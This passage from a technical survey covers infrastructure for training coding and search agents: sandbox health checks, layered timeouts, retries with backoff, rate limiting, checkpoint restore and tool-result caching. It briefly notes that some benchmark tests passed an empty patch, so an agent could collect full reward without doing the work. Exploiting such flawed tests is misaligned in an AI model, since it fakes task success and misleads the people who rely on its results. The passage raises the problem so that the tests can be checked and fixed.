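A container can be running before the program that accepts its commands has started. Sandman hands over a sandbox only after it passes a Kubernetes readiness probe and answers a separate health check. Yan and colleagues turned off the readiness probe for CubeSandbox, a third system in the burst tests, because it failed on Amazon's installation. Only 7,740 of 10,000 sandboxes then ran their first command successfully. Retrying that command for up to ten seconds raised the number to 8,860, which suggests that some sandboxes had just needed more time.

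Checking readiness can overload the cluster if thousands of clients keep asking whether their sandboxes have started. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework from Microsoft Research and two universities that avoids this. Its sandbox service keeps one connection open to Kubernetes, receives each change of state as it happens, and wakes the client waiting for it.

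A sandbox can also pass a health check and still be unable to do work. At Amazon, processes left over from timed-out commands blocked some sandboxes, but the health check still reported them as healthy. The engineers added a probe that executes a command.

A working sandbox may still contain useless tests, so before training, Yan and colleagues run each task's tests on a known correct patch, which should pass, and on an empty patch, which should fail. The empty patch passed the tests for two tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software issues, so an agent could have earned full reward on those tasks without changing any code.

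### Commands and layered timeouts

Sandman and Orchard both add a small command server to each sandbox when it starts, so engineers don't have to rebuild the image for every task. Commands then go straight to the sandbox's network address. The standard Kubernetes method sends each command through the cluster's central server, which also creates and deletes sandboxes.

Peng and colleagues measured an average latency of 0.28 seconds per command with Orchard, compared with 0.75 for E2B and 2.05 for Modal, both commercial services. Over 50 commands, that adds up to 14 seconds with Orchard and about 102 with Modal. Yan and colleagues report a median of 2.0 milliseconds for Sandman, but they used a different benchmark and a command that does nothing, so their result isn't directly comparable with Orchard's.

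Peng and colleagues also created 1,000 sandboxes in parallel, ran four commands in each and deleted them. All of them succeeded. The whole test took 26 seconds, and creating a sandbox took 11.75 seconds on average, with the images already on the machines. The cluster they describe has 1,024 GiB of memory, enough for only 128 sandboxes at the standard 8 GiB each, so this test probably reserved less memory per sandbox or did not hold all 1,000 at once.

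Agents write commands that break things in ways an ordinary user's rarely would. In an older version of Sandman, a command with an unfinished block of text waited 300 seconds before timing out. A syntax check now rejects such commands in about 4 milliseconds. A command that printed endlessly filled 2 GiB of memory and crashed the server in under ten seconds, so the server now discards most of the excess output. Some commands start processes that keep running after the command times out, so both systems stop the whole process group, although in Sandman a process that has moved to its own session can escape this.

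Orchard sets separate time limits for creating the sandbox, waiting for the model, running a command, shutting down, and evaluating the reward as a whole. If the entire rollout had only one limit, a command that hangs could use up all the remaining time. A separate limit makes the command fail early, so the agent may be able to try something else.

Orchard also waits a short random time before creating each sandbox, which keeps hundreds of rollouts from sending their requests at the same instant. If a sandbox crashes because it ran out of resources, Orchard gives the next attempt more processor time and memory. The extra resources can also change the reward. Yan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose correct patches ran out of memory at 8 GiB but passed at 16 GiB.

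### Warm pools

A warm pool is a set of sandboxes that the system starts in advance. This moves image pulls and startup out of the rollout, but the waiting sandboxes take up CPU and memory, and each one can be used only for tasks that need its image.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping pools of idle sandboxes at several stages of preparation. A sandbox might have only the basic runtime, or also the right tools, the repository, or the installed dependencies. The scheduler would pick the idle sandbox closest to what the rollout needs. This could reduce waste, since several tasks can share a sandbox that has only the basic runtime, but the study did not test the idea.

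Yan and colleagues tested a simpler pool, used only for grading, in three pairs of training runs. With the pool, 93 to 96% of gradings used sandboxes that were already running, and the typical wait fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12. The runs with the pool reserved 2.46 times as many processor-hours for sandboxes as the runs without it.

The runs with the pool reached step 24 about 9% sooner, but in two of the three pairs most of that lead came from a first step that was some 400 seconds shorter, far more than the pool could have saved. Over the remaining steps, the runs with the pool were on average 8.7 seconds faster per step, with a 95% confidence interval from 38.4 seconds faster to 21.0 seconds slower, so they did not establish a lasting speed-up. However, much of the extra cost may be avoidable. In simulations based on recorded requests, removing idle sandboxes after 5 minutes instead of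 35 roughly halved the idle time, and the pool still served about 95% or more of requests.

A pool that is too small can increase delays. In a later experiment, Yan and colleagues capped the pool at 32 sandboxes and replaced used ones at 0.3 per second. About half of gradings waited for a new sandbox, typically for 39 seconds. Getting a grading sandbox took 13.3% of step time, compared with 4.5% in the runs that created each one on demand. That pool also reused sandboxes after restoring their original state. Sandman now creates sandboxes on demand by default and offers warm pools as an option.

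### Cleaning up after a timeout

Suppose a trainer requests a sandbox, times out after 60 seconds and sends a new request. If Kubernetes had already accepted the first request, that sandbox may still start a few seconds later. Because no process is waiting for it, it isn't deleted and continues to occupy processors and memory. The cluster then has less room for new sandboxes, which makes further timeouts more likely. In one stress test at Amazon, 5,904 sandboxes stayed until Kubernetes removed them at the end of the job. At the peak, there were at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agents that could use them.

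Yan and colleagues identify three ways in which this happens, and Sandman handles each one separately:

- The caller times out or cancels during creation. Sandman sees the creation through anyway, then deletes the sandbox or adds it to the warm pool.
- Kubernetes creates the sandbox but returns an error. Sandman looks it up by name and deletes it only if it carries the identifier of the original request, since another job might own a sandbox with the same name.
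- The deletion fails, or the confirmation gets lost. Sandman repeats the deletion until Kubernetes confirms it.

If the trainer disappears, Kubernetes removes its remaining sandboxes, because each one has a record of the job that owns it. In a test with 300 creation requests and random cancellations, Sandman and agent-sandbox left no sandboxes behind. OpenSandbox, another open-source manager, left 191 sandboxes from 215 cancelled requests. The test set their lifetime to four hours, and they would have disappeared much sooner with the default of ten minutes.

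Orchard clients send heartbeats, short messages signalling that they still need a sandbox, and a background process deletes any sandbox whose heartbeat has expired. This also catches leaks that nobody foresaw. Sandman doesn't catch these because it has no regular sweep for abandoned sandboxes. However, an abandoned sandbox in Orchard stays until its heartbeat expires, and a client that stalls for too long could lose a sandbox it still needs.

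### Restoring a crashed sandbox

If a stateless service such as a temperature converter crashes, the caller can send the same request to another copy. A coding sandbox, however, keeps the changes made by earlier commands. By the 15th action, an agent may have installed a package, started a database and edited three files. If the sandbox then crashes, a new container from the original image will have none of these changes, but the model's context will still describe them.

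Rerunning the old commands does not reliably restore a crashed sandbox. If the crash happened while a command was adding a line to a file, it may be unclear whether the line was written, and running the command again could add it twice. Restoring only the repository leaves out installed packages and running processes. If only the files are restored, they may no longer match the state of the database.

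Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, express the requirement as a matching set for each completed action k:

```
P_k = (L_k, F_k, R_k)
```

L_k is the model's context, F_k the files and R_k the running processes. All three must come from the same point. If the files come from action 12 and the context from action 15, the model will proceed as if edits made after action 12 were still in the files.

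Belayer saves this state while the model is writing its next message and the sandbox is idle. Sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetime waiting in this way in the runs Yan and colleagues sampled. Belayer pauses every process, copies the files that have changed since the container started, and uses a Linux tool called CRIU to save the processes and their memory. The checkpoint becomes valid only when both parts are complete. After a crash, Belayer starts a fresh container, restores the files and then the processes, and returns the model to the matching context. The model then writes new actions, which may differ from the lost ones.

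Saving takes time, so Belayer compares the expected benefit with the expected delay:

```
benefit = p · C
delay   = E[max(c − R, 0)]
```

Here p is the probability of a crash at the next step, C is the time needed to redo the work since the last checkpoint, c is the time needed to save, and R is the time until the model finishes its message. Belayer saves if the benefit is at least as large as the delay and the system is not too busy. With a 1% crash probability and 300 seconds of unsaved work, the benefit is 3 seconds. If saving takes 5 seconds and the model will write for another 10, saving causes no delay, so Belayer saves. If the model will instead finish in 1 second, the delay is 4 seconds and Belayer waits for a later action.

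Zhou and colleagues compared restarting crashed rollouts from the beginning with restoring them from checkpoints. They ran 128 rollouts with a 32-billion-parameter model and crashed containers with a probability of 1% per step, which gives a 20-step rollout about an 18% chance of at least one crash. Restarting made the rollout stage 48.7% longer on average, while restoring added 1.5%. Restarting added so much time because the median rollout lasted nearly eight minutes, and one that restarts late can hold up the whole batch. The slowdown was smaller in simulations with larger batches, because other rollouts could run in the meantime.

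The time added by saving checkpoints depends heavily on the storage. The next table gives the increase in total running time at the same crash rate, compared with a run without crashes or checkpoints.

| When the system saves | Hard disk | Solid-state drive |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 276.7% | 12.5% |
| After every third action | 44.4% | 6.3% |
| Belayer's rule | 21.6% | 2.1% |

On the hard disk, checkpointing after every action would have been far worse than the restarts it was meant to prevent. Belayer's rule made 46 checkpoints there, compared with 1,143 for checkpointing after every action.

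To check that the restored state was correct, Zhou and colleagues interrupted three scripted sequences of six actions at random moments. In all 593 trials that interrupted a running sequence, the final files and process state matched those of an undisturbed run. In 63 of those trials, no checkpoint was ready, so the sequence started over. The scripts covered many kinds of file operations and changes in memory, but real agents run a much wider range of software. The researchers also chose the 1% crash rate rather than measuring it, and checkpoints would be less valuable if crashes were rarer.

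Belayer can restore only what is inside the container, so returning to an earlier checkpoint does not undo an agent's change to a record on a remote server. The system also has to detect the fault. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an artificial out-of-memory error reached the model as ordinary command output. The model treated it as a memory problem in the task and changed its next action, and the real bug stayed hidden.

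## Timeouts, retries and rate limits

A system can restore a crashed sandbox only after detecting the crash. A search or test run that never returns produces no error to detect, so the caller needs rules for how long to wait and whether to try again. The usual rules are a deadline for each call and a limited number of retries with growing delays. A third rule, the token bucket, spaces out requests so that fewer fail.

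### Deadlines

A deadline, or timeout, is the longest the caller will wait for one call. In the earlier example, 99% of checks took 5 seconds and the other 1% took a minute, so nearly every synchronous step lasted a minute. Suppose the trainer abandons any check after 10 seconds and sends it again. If slowness is random, 99% of the second attempts return within 5 seconds, so those answers get their rewards after 15 seconds. Only one check in 10,000 is slow twice, so about 5% of steps take longer than 15 seconds.

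A deadline does harm if the answer itself makes the check slow. A test suite that needs 60 seconds will hit a 10-second deadline every time, and three attempts will use 30 seconds of sandbox time without producing a result. Engineers therefore need to know why the slowest calls are slow, which a list of past running times won't show.

A timeout can also expire before a computation starts if it counts time spent waiting in a queue. ModelScope's *Post training*, a guide for developers, includes code that runs each reward computation in a pool of threads and sets a deadline for the result. That deadline includes any time the computation spends waiting for a free thread. If 64 answers each need 5 seconds of checking and the pool has eight threads, the last eight checks can't start until 35 seconds have passed, so a 30-second deadline would expire before they began.

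The deadline in this code also ends only the wait for a result. Python can't stop a running thread from outside, so the computation keeps its thread after the deadline. An infinite loop would occupy its thread for the rest of the run, and eight answers with such loops would block the whole pool. With a sandbox, the system can kill the whole process.

One version of verl's `naive` reward manager scores answers one at a time in the main training process. A single answer can hold up the entire run, for example if it is a long, repetitive text that makes pattern matching extremely slow. Developers can set a time limit per answer, after which the manager assigns a reward of 0 and moves on. The limit is off by default, and it relies on an operating-system alarm that works only in a program's main thread. In any other thread, the manager runs with no limit and gives no warning. Anyone who sets the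 limit should test it with a scoring function that sleeps past it.

### Adaptive limits for code

A generated program in an infinite loop looks the same as a slow but correct one until the correct one finishes. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write code, with a fixed limit of 30 seconds per test case. About 5% of prompts hit the limit, and the programs that did so received no reward.

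In the running example, about 26 of the 512 answers (5%) contain programs that run for 30 seconds. If every other program takes one second, those 26 use about 60% of all sandbox time. They also make a synchronous trainer wait 30 seconds at nearly every step.

The reward stage took nearly 22% of total training time in this run, but that share depends on how fast the other stages are. With ordinary batches, Gao and colleagues measured 13% for code, 7% for answers scored by a language-model judge and 5% for mathematics. This run used their tail batching method, which starts 25% more prompts and answers than it needs and keeps the ones that finish first. It runs the prompts that produce long answers later, in a separate step. This shortens rollouts, so reward computation takes up a larger share of the total.

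RollPacker replaces the fixed limit with one that adapts to each test case. It records T_anchor, the longest time that any correct answer has needed on that test so far, and sets

```
limit = min( max(2 s, 1.5 · T_anchor), 30 s )
```

The time limit is 1.5 times the run time of the slowest correct program, with a minimum of 2 seconds and a maximum of 30. If that program took 4 seconds, the limit is 6 seconds. The factor of 1.5 leaves some room for busy processors. In a coding run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the adaptive limit made rollout and scoring together 1.6 times as fast on average. It helped mainly in steps with short rollouts, because in long steps most tests could run while the last rollouts were still finishing.

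The adaptive limit is part of a larger reward scheduler, which also scores each answer as soon as it is complete. The scheduler runs the judge model on the same GPUs as the policy because a judge with its own GPU used only about 23% of that GPU's processing capacity. To save GPU memory, the scheduler keeps many of the judge's layers in main memory and loads them when needed.

On a mix of mathematics, code and general questions, adding the whole scheduler made training 1.55 times as fast for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.12 times for a 32-billion-parameter one. In a separate comparison, early scoring alone made training 1.48 and 1.18 times as fast, respectively. The adaptive limit therefore probably contributes much less on mixed tasks than the figure of 1.6 for code suggests.

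The rule can also reject correct programs. Suppose a task has a clever solution that runs in 1 second and a straightforward one that takes 10. If the policy finds the clever solution first, the limit is 2 seconds and the straightforward solution gets zero reward. If it finds the straightforward one first, the limit is 15 seconds and both pass. The limit can rise gradually, since a correct program that takes 1.8 seconds would raise it to 2.7, but there may be no correct programs with running times in between.

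A test that no answer has passed yet has no anchor, so its limit should start at 30 seconds. Treating the missing anchor as zero would give a limit of 2 seconds and reject every slower solution. Engineers could also time a known solution before training and use that time as the first anchor.

Overloaded machines cause a similar problem. If contention doubles running times, a program that normally takes as long as the anchor will exceed the limit. Measuring processor time instead of elapsed time would avoid this, but programs that sleep or wait for a network would then need a second limit on elapsed time.

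In programming contests, speed is part of the task, so rejecting slow programs does little harm. Rejecting them matters more for simulations, or for the model-training programs that Yang and colleagues studied, where slower programs could score higher. RollPacker's validation scores stayed close to verl's, which is some evidence that the rule rejected few useful answers, but the comparison tested the whole system on mixed tasks. A direct test would rerun a sample of the rejected programs with the full 30 seconds and count how many pass.

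### Separate limits for each stage

Coding agents need much longer time limits. Like Orchard, *LEGO-RL* sets a separate limit for each stage. The limits below come from one example task, and the times come from 3,699 training rollouts with one of *LEGO-RL*'s agent programs.

| Stage | Median time | 99th percentile | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox setup | 7.7 s | 275 s | 1,800 s (image build) |
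| Agent's work | 708 s | 2,801 s | 3,000 s |
| Verification | 4.1 s | 929 s | 3,000 s |

With a single limit of 3,000 seconds for the whole rollout, an agent that worked for 2,800 seconds would leave at most 200 for verification. If the test suite were slow, the agent could then lose the reward for a correct patch. Separate limits prevent this, but they add up to 7,800 seconds, or 2 hours and 10 minutes.

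The verification limit is 50 minutes, more than 700 times the median verification time, so a verifier that hangs can occupy its sandbox for that long. Lowering the limit to a few minutes would cut off some real test runs. LEGO-RL trains on 512 answers per step, and at the rates in the table, about five verifications per step take longer than 15 minutes.

Long time limits cause less delay in asynchronous training, because other rollouts can continue while slow ones finish. When the LEGO-RL developers used the same software to screen tasks in synchronous batches, 31 batches stalled for a median of 38.7 minutes while the slowest rollouts finished.

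### Retries with growing delays

Retrying a call helps if the cause of the failure is likely to be temporary, such as a dropped connection or an overloaded server, but it won't fix a malformed query. A failed unit test is a valid result, so the system should not retry it as if the call had failed.

Suppose 5% of searches fail at random and an answer needs 33 of them. Without retries, the answer has an 82% chance of losing at least one search. With up to three attempts per search, the chance drops to about 0.4%, or roughly two in every 512 answers. This assumes that failures are independent, but during an outage all three attempts are likely to fail for the same reason.

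The standard way to space out retries is exponential backoff, which doubles the maximum delay after each failure:

```
delay before retry k = random(0, min(cap, base · 2^(k−1)))
```

With a base of 1 second and a cap of 30, the first four retries wait random times of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. The growing delays give an overloaded server more time to recover, and the randomness spreads out retries when many calls fail together. If 512 sandbox requests fail at once and each waits a random time between 0 and 60 seconds, the server receives about nine retries per second, rather than all 512 at once after a fixed 60-second wait.

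A limit on attempts also sets an upper bound on how long one call can take:

```
longest time = attempts · deadline + sum of the longest delays
```

Five attempts with a 10-second deadline and the delays above take at most 50 + 15 = 65 seconds.

*Code-A1* uses a fixed delay instead. It allows 10 seconds per execution and up to five attempts, with 60 seconds between them, so an answer can take 290 seconds (5 × 10 + 4 × 60) before Code-A1 gives up and assigns a reward of zero. A separate script checks the sandbox server every 30 seconds and restarts its containers if it finds a fault. The one-minute delay leaves time for this restart but is far longer than necessary for a brief network fault, and in a synchronous step all the other answers have to wait too.

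Code-A1 also combines the sandbox requests for a training step into one, which reduces the simultaneous load on the server, but a retry then repeats everything in the combined request. An infinite loop in one program can also use up the time for all of them. Code-A1's validation script deals with this by setting a separate alarm for each program.

### Retry storms

Retries can make an overload worse. Suppose a search provider normally answers in 2 seconds but takes 12 under heavy load. With a 10-second deadline, every call times out, although the provider still finishes the work. The callers then send the same queries again, so the provider does at least twice the work and nobody receives a result. Engineers call this a retry storm, and it can continue after the original cause of the overload is gone.

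If each attempt fails with probability f and the caller makes at most m attempts, the average number of attempts per call is

```
(1 − f^m) / (1 − f)
```

If a client tries each call up to five times, a 5% failure rate adds about 5% to the load. A 50% failure rate nearly doubles the load, and a complete outage multiplies it by five.

Retries at different levels of the software multiply. If the search client, the scoring function and the trainer each make up to three attempts, a single query can reach the provider 27 times. To avoid this, engineers can allow retries at only one level. They can also add a circuit breaker, which stops all calls when most are failing and sends an occasional test call until the service recovers. Pacing requests also helps, as it did in Yan and colleagues' sandbox tests.

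### Calls with side effects

A web search changes nothing that the answer's score depends on, so repeating one only uses money and quota. *RollArt* notes that developers can implement most reward calculations as stateless functions, which keep nothing from one call to the next, so these are also safe to repeat. A unit-test run is safe to repeat if each attempt starts in a fresh sandbox.

Calls during the rollout often have lasting effects. Suppose an agent has to order one keyboard in a simulated shop. The shop records the order, but its reply gets lost and the call times out. To the caller, this looks the same as a request that never arrived. If the system repeats the call, the shop records a second order, and a checker that requires exactly one gives the agent zero reward. If the request never arrived and the system doesn't repeat it, there is no order, and the agent also gets zero.

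The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller attaches to an action and reuses for every retry. The server stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the stored result without repeating the action. The server has to save the key and the action's effect in a single operation, because a crash between the two would again leave it unclear whether the action had happened.

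Ordinary shell commands have no such keys, so restoring a checkpoint after a crash, as Belayer does, is safer than repeating the command.

### Spacing out requests with a token bucket

Providers deliberately reject requests above their rate limits, so callers do better to stay below the limit than to retry. The token bucket that paces sandbox creation in Amazon's Sandman also works for searches. Its tokens are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with tokens of text. With a refill rate of r tokens per second and a capacity of b, each request follows these steps:

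```
tokens = min(b, tokens + r · seconds since the last update)
if tokens ≥ 1:   subtract 1 and send the request
otherwise:       wait (1 − tokens) / r seconds, then repeat
```

In any period of t seconds, the bucket releases at most b + r · t requests.

At about 33 searches per answer, a published count for VeriScore, the 512 answers in the running example need 16,896 searches. If the provider accepts 50 requests per second, one step's searches take

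```
16,896 / 50 ≈ 338 seconds ≈ 5.6 minutes
```

however many reward workers are waiting. The longer answers from Chen and colleagues' trained model, with about 40 claims each, would take nearly 7 minutes. Over 200 steps, 5.6 minutes per step comes to almost 19 hours, whereas the 5-second checker would need about 17 minutes with unlimited capacity. To complete a step's searches in 5 seconds, the provider would have to accept about 3,400 requests per second.

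Asynchronous training can do other work during this time, but it can't exceed the rate limit. At 50 searches per second and 33 per answer, the run can score at most about 1.5 answers per second. Retries also use tokens. If 5% of attempts fail and the workers keep retrying, a step needs about 17,800 requests and takes 5.9 minutes.

The bucket's capacity determines how large a burst it allows. LangWatch's *Rate limits*, the documentation for a gateway that forwards requests to language models, describes a bucket that can hold a full minute's requests. With a limit of 3,000 per minute, a caller that has been idle could send 3,000 requests at once and another 3,000 during the next minute. A provider that counts requests in fixed one-minute windows might reject half of them. Vector Institute's *Rate Limiter* documents a Python tool with separate settings for the rate and the largest burst, so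 developers can choose a smaller capacity. The tool can also enforce daily limits, which matter in long runs. At 16,896 searches per step, a quota of one million searches a day would last 59 steps.

LangWatch warns that each copy of its gateway keeps its own bucket, so with N copies a caller can send up to N times the configured limit. Similarly, eight reward workers that each have a bucket of 50 requests per second could send 400 per second in total. Dividing the limit gives each worker 6.25 per second, which keeps the total at 50 but wastes capacity if the work is uneven. A worker with 25% more searches than average would need 422 seconds instead of 338, and couldn't use the other workers' unused share. A single bucket for all workers avoids this but requires every request to go through a shared service.

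Providers of hosted language-model judges often limit tokens as well as requests. Suppose a provider allows 3,000 requests and one million tokens per minute, and each call uses 2,000 tokens. The token limit allows only 500 calls per minute, so judging 512 answers with one call each takes about a minute.

The exact number of text tokens a call uses is known only once the reply is complete. An AWS gateway estimates the input tokens before it forwards a request and records the actual input and output tokens afterwards. If many calls start together, their total can exceed the limit before the gateway records their actual usage.

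### How many calls to keep open

A token bucket controls how often calls start, while a concurrency limit controls how many can be open at the same time. Little's law, a basic result from queueing theory, connects the two:

```
calls in flight = rate · latency
```

Little's law holds for averages in a steady state. In the running example, 50 searches per second at 2 seconds each means 100 calls in flight. Allowing 1,000 would not speed anything up, because the other 900 would be waiting for rate-limit tokens. Allowing only 20 would reduce the rate to 10 searches per second, and a step's searches would take 28 minutes. Li and colleagues use the same law to relate the number of rollouts in a training pool to the time each one waits there.

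The number of open calls needed to reach the provider's rate limit grows with latency, from 25 at half a second per search to 500 at 10 seconds.

A concurrency limit also gives some protection against retry storms. If the provider slows from 2 seconds per search to 10, a token bucket alone would keep sending 50 requests per second, and the number of open calls would grow to 500. A limit of 100 open calls would automatically reduce the rate to 10 requests per second. Search callers still need both controls, because the concurrency limit alone would allow 200 requests per second when each search takes half a second.

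Ding describes verl's `limit` manager as a concurrency limit, which doesn't cap requests or text tokens per minute. To limit those rates, developers can add token buckets inside the scoring function or write their own reward manager, which verl supports.

The cap also applies to scoring functions rather than individual searches. If each scoring function sends 33 searches in parallel, a cap of 100 allows up to 3,300 searches at once, and a cap of three allows about 100. verl creates a separate manager in each reward worker, so unless the workers share the cap, eight workers could have 264 searches open even with a cap of one each.

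## Caching search results and tool outputs

A cache stores earlier results and returns them when the same request is made again. A request whose result is in the cache (a hit) never reaches the provider, so it doesn't count toward the rate limit and takes almost no time. Any other request (a miss) goes to the provider as usual. In the running example, one step's 16,896 searches take 338 seconds at 50 per second. If a third of them were hits, the remaining 11,264 would take 225 seconds.

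Caching helps less with the slowest calls. If 1% of searches are slow, a cache that answers 90% of all searches would still leave about 17 slow ones per step.

### Keys and expiry

The simplest case is a web search stored under its exact query. One search does not affect the next, so the cache only needs a key that contains everything that can change the result:

```
key = (query, search engine, settings, date)
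```

The settings include the language, the region and the number of results. If two jobs share a cache and the key omits the number of results, a job that requests ten may get the three cached for the other job. For a page fetch, the key contains the web address instead of the query.

Most caches also normalize requests, such as by removing extra spaces and converting text to lowercase, so that trivial differences don't cause misses, but this can't catch every variation. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, still had misses after extensive crawling because agents wrote the same argument in slightly different ways.

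An entry also needs an expiry time, after which the cache treats it as missing. Putting the date in the key has the same effect as an expiry at midnight. The right lifetime depends on when requests repeat. The rollouts in a group share the same prompt and policy, so they often send the same queries within minutes of each other. The prompt comes back in the next epoch (full pass through the training prompts). If an epoch takes 12 hours, a lifetime of 6 hours catches only the repeats within a group. A lifetime of 24 hours also catches repeats from the previous epoch, but some results will be up to a day old.

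If eight rollouts in a group send the same query in the same second, all eight miss the cache because no result has arrived yet. The cache can avoid the duplicate searches by sending only the first request and making the other seven wait for its result.

*WeAgent-MMSearch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple cache, built because a few slow searches could hold up a whole group of rollouts. It matches normalized requests exactly and stores only successful responses. All workers read the same fixed copy, misses go to the live search engine, and periodic refreshes add new results. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes reusing results for identical queries during reinforcement learning, mainly to control the cost of web retrieval.

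### Commands that depend on earlier commands

Exact matching fails for sandboxes because a command's output can depend on the commands run before it. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that prints a file with `cat foo.py`, patches the file and prints it again. A cache keyed only on the command would return the old text, and the agent might conclude that its patch had failed.

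The same problem arises between tasks. In one of their tests, agents answer questions about videos and can request captions for a range of segments. Rollouts on two different videos may both ask for segments 0 to 10, and a cache without the video in its key would give one of them captions for the wrong video.

TVCACHE uses the history of commands in its cache keys, because storing a copy of the sandbox's entire state for every call would take far too much memory. Two sandboxes that start from the same image and run the same commands in the same order should end up in the same state.

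### How TVCACHE works

TVCACHE keeps a tool call graph for each task, which all rollouts for that task share, including those in later epochs. The root represents the clean sandbox. Each node below it holds one call with its arguments, the result and sometimes a snapshot, which is a copy of the sandbox saved just after the call. A path from the root is a sequence of calls that some rollout has made.

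When a rollout makes a new call, TVCACHE does the following:

1. It takes the rollout's full list of calls, including the new one, and follows them from the root for as long as they match. This is called longest-prefix matching.
2. If the whole list matches, it returns the stored result without running anything.
3. If only part of the list matches and the last matching node has a snapshot, it makes a copy of that sandbox (a fork), runs the remaining calls there and adds the new result to the graph.
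4. If that node has no snapshot, it runs the whole list in a new sandbox.

TVCACHE saves a snapshot only when the call took longer to run than the sandbox would take to save and restore. It usually saves one after compiling a large program, but not after reading a small file. Rollouts never work directly in a saved sandbox, so they can't change it for other rollouts.

Forking a sandbox also takes time, so TVCACHE tries to do it before a rollout needs the copy. It starts clean sandboxes before each training step and prepares a spare copy of each saved sandbox in the background. If no copy is ready, the rollout waits. When a task exceeds its limit on saved sandboxes, TVCACHE deletes the branches that seem least likely to be reused.

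Suppose two rollouts, A and B, share three commands and then diverge. Saving a sandbox takes 3 seconds and restoring it takes 2, so TVCACHE saves the state after any command that takes more than 5 seconds. An asterisk marks a snapshot:

```
root
 └─ install packages (40 s)*
     └─ edit settings (1 s)
         └─ build (60 s)*
             ├─ run tests (20 s)*               A
             └─ edit foo.py (1 s)               B
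                 └─ run tests (20 s)*           B
```

A runs first. Its commands take 121 seconds and its three snapshots add 9, for a total of 130. B's first three commands are cache hits. Its edit to `foo.py` is new, so TVCACHE restores the sandbox saved after the build and runs the edit there. B then runs the same test command as A, but after different earlier commands, so the cache misses and the tests run again. B takes 2 + 1 + 20 + 3 = 26 seconds, compared with 122 without the cache.

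The two rollouts together take 156 seconds of tool time instead of 243. But if both belong to the same synchronous step, the step gets no shorter, because A still has to run everything and also save the snapshots. Caching helps more in the next epoch, when both paths are already in the graph.

The order of the commands also affects how much time the cache saves. If the settings edit had come after the build, the shared path would end at a one-second command with no snapshot. Under the published rule, TVCACHE would rerun all three commands in a new sandbox, which takes 101 seconds. Restoring the sandbox saved after the build and repeating the edit would take 3 seconds.

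Developers can reduce such misses by marking the tools that never change the sandbox. TVCACHE then leaves calls to those tools out of the path. In the video test, only loading and preprocessing a video change the state, so two rollouts can make the same caption and visual description calls in opposite orders, and the later rollout gets hits for both. By default, TVCACHE treats every shell command as changing the sandbox.

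### What TVCACHE gained in tests

Kumar and colleagues tested TVCACHE on terminal tasks, database queries and video questions. The table gives the hit rate averaged over epochs and the median time per tool call.

| Workload and model size | Hit rate | Without cache | With TVCACHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal, easy, 4B | 20.2% | 8.67 s | 1.40 s |
| Terminal, easy, 14B | 25.3% | 8.07 s | 2.35 s |
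| Terminal, medium, 4B | 14.2% | 18.68 s | 2.70 s |
| Terminal, medium, 14B | 16.7% | 36.23 s | 6.53 s |
| Database queries, 7B | 33.1% | – | – |
| Video questions, 30B | 64.3% | – | – |

The paper's two headline results, hit rates of up to 70% and a 6.9-fold reduction in median call time, come from different workloads. The 6.9-fold reduction is for the medium terminal tasks with the smaller model, where only 14% of calls hit the cache. Hits alone can hardly explain a reduction that large. If 14% of calls became instant and the rest stayed the same, the new median would equal the old 42nd percentile, which is unlikely to be seven times shorter than the old median. Kumar and colleagues found in further experiments that most of the gain came from preparing sandboxes in advance, so a pool of ready sandboxes might achieve much of it without any cache.

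The high hit rate for video also overstates the savings. The prompt tells the agent to load and preprocess the video first, so nearly every rollout gets two hits. Both calls are very fast anyway, because the researchers had already preprocessed the videos. Caption requests, which take segment numbers as arguments, also hit often, and the cache cut the use of paid language-model tokens to a third. Tools that take a written question rarely hit, since agents phrase the same question in different ways. Exact caching would probably work poorly for a claim checker's searches for the same reason, since those queries are also free text.

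For database queries, a hit took 6.5 milliseconds and an ordinary call 56.6. Kumar and colleagues calculate an expected speed-up of 2.9 times from this and the 33.1% hit rate, but their figures give much less:

```
average time = 0.331 · 6.5 + 0.669 · 56.6 ≈ 40 ms
speed-up     = 56.6 / 40 ≈ 1.4
```

Tool calls took up only 7% of rollout time in this workload, so the cache would shorten an average rollout by about 2%.

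Rewards during training followed nearly the same curve with and without TVCACHE in all three workloads. This is good evidence against large errors, though a few wrong results would be hard to see in such curves.

The claim that a cache hit is always correct holds only if a command's arguments and the state of the sandbox determine its output. They don't for commands that read the clock, download the newest version of a package or run tests that sometimes fail by chance. In those cases, the cache returns the first outcome to every later rollout on that path. Tests whose verdicts depend on the conditions of execution, like those the Sandman team found, carry the same risk.

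Forks may also differ from the original sandbox. For terminal tasks, TVCACHE copies a container with Docker's commit function and separately restores the environment variables and working directory. Commit saves files but not running processes, so if an agent has started a database server, the server won't be running in the fork, even though the command that started it is in the history. Belayer avoids this by saving processes as well as files.

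### Near matches and replayed searches

Exact matching misses a query that asks the same thing in other words. A semantic cache converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the stored query with the most similar embedding. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)
```

Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. If the best match's similarity is above a chosen threshold, the cache returns the result stored for that match.

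*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks a cache before running live searches when training research agents. It looks first for an exact match, then for a similar stored query. If both fail, it sends the search to the live engine and stores the result. For web pages it accepts only an exact match on the full address, which makes sense because two similar addresses can lead to unrelated pages.

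In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) train agents to answer questions about images by searching the web, but replace the live search engine with saved responses during training. They saved tool calls and responses in a replay dictionary while creating the training questions and running earlier experiments. During training, the system compares each new call with the stored keys and returns the most similar entry if its cosine similarity exceeds 0.75. Otherwise the policy receives a tool error.

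They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, the same batch as in the running example. Each rollout could make up to six tool calls, so replay replaced up to 307,200 live calls. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.58% |
| Two existing datasets, live tools | 44.06% |
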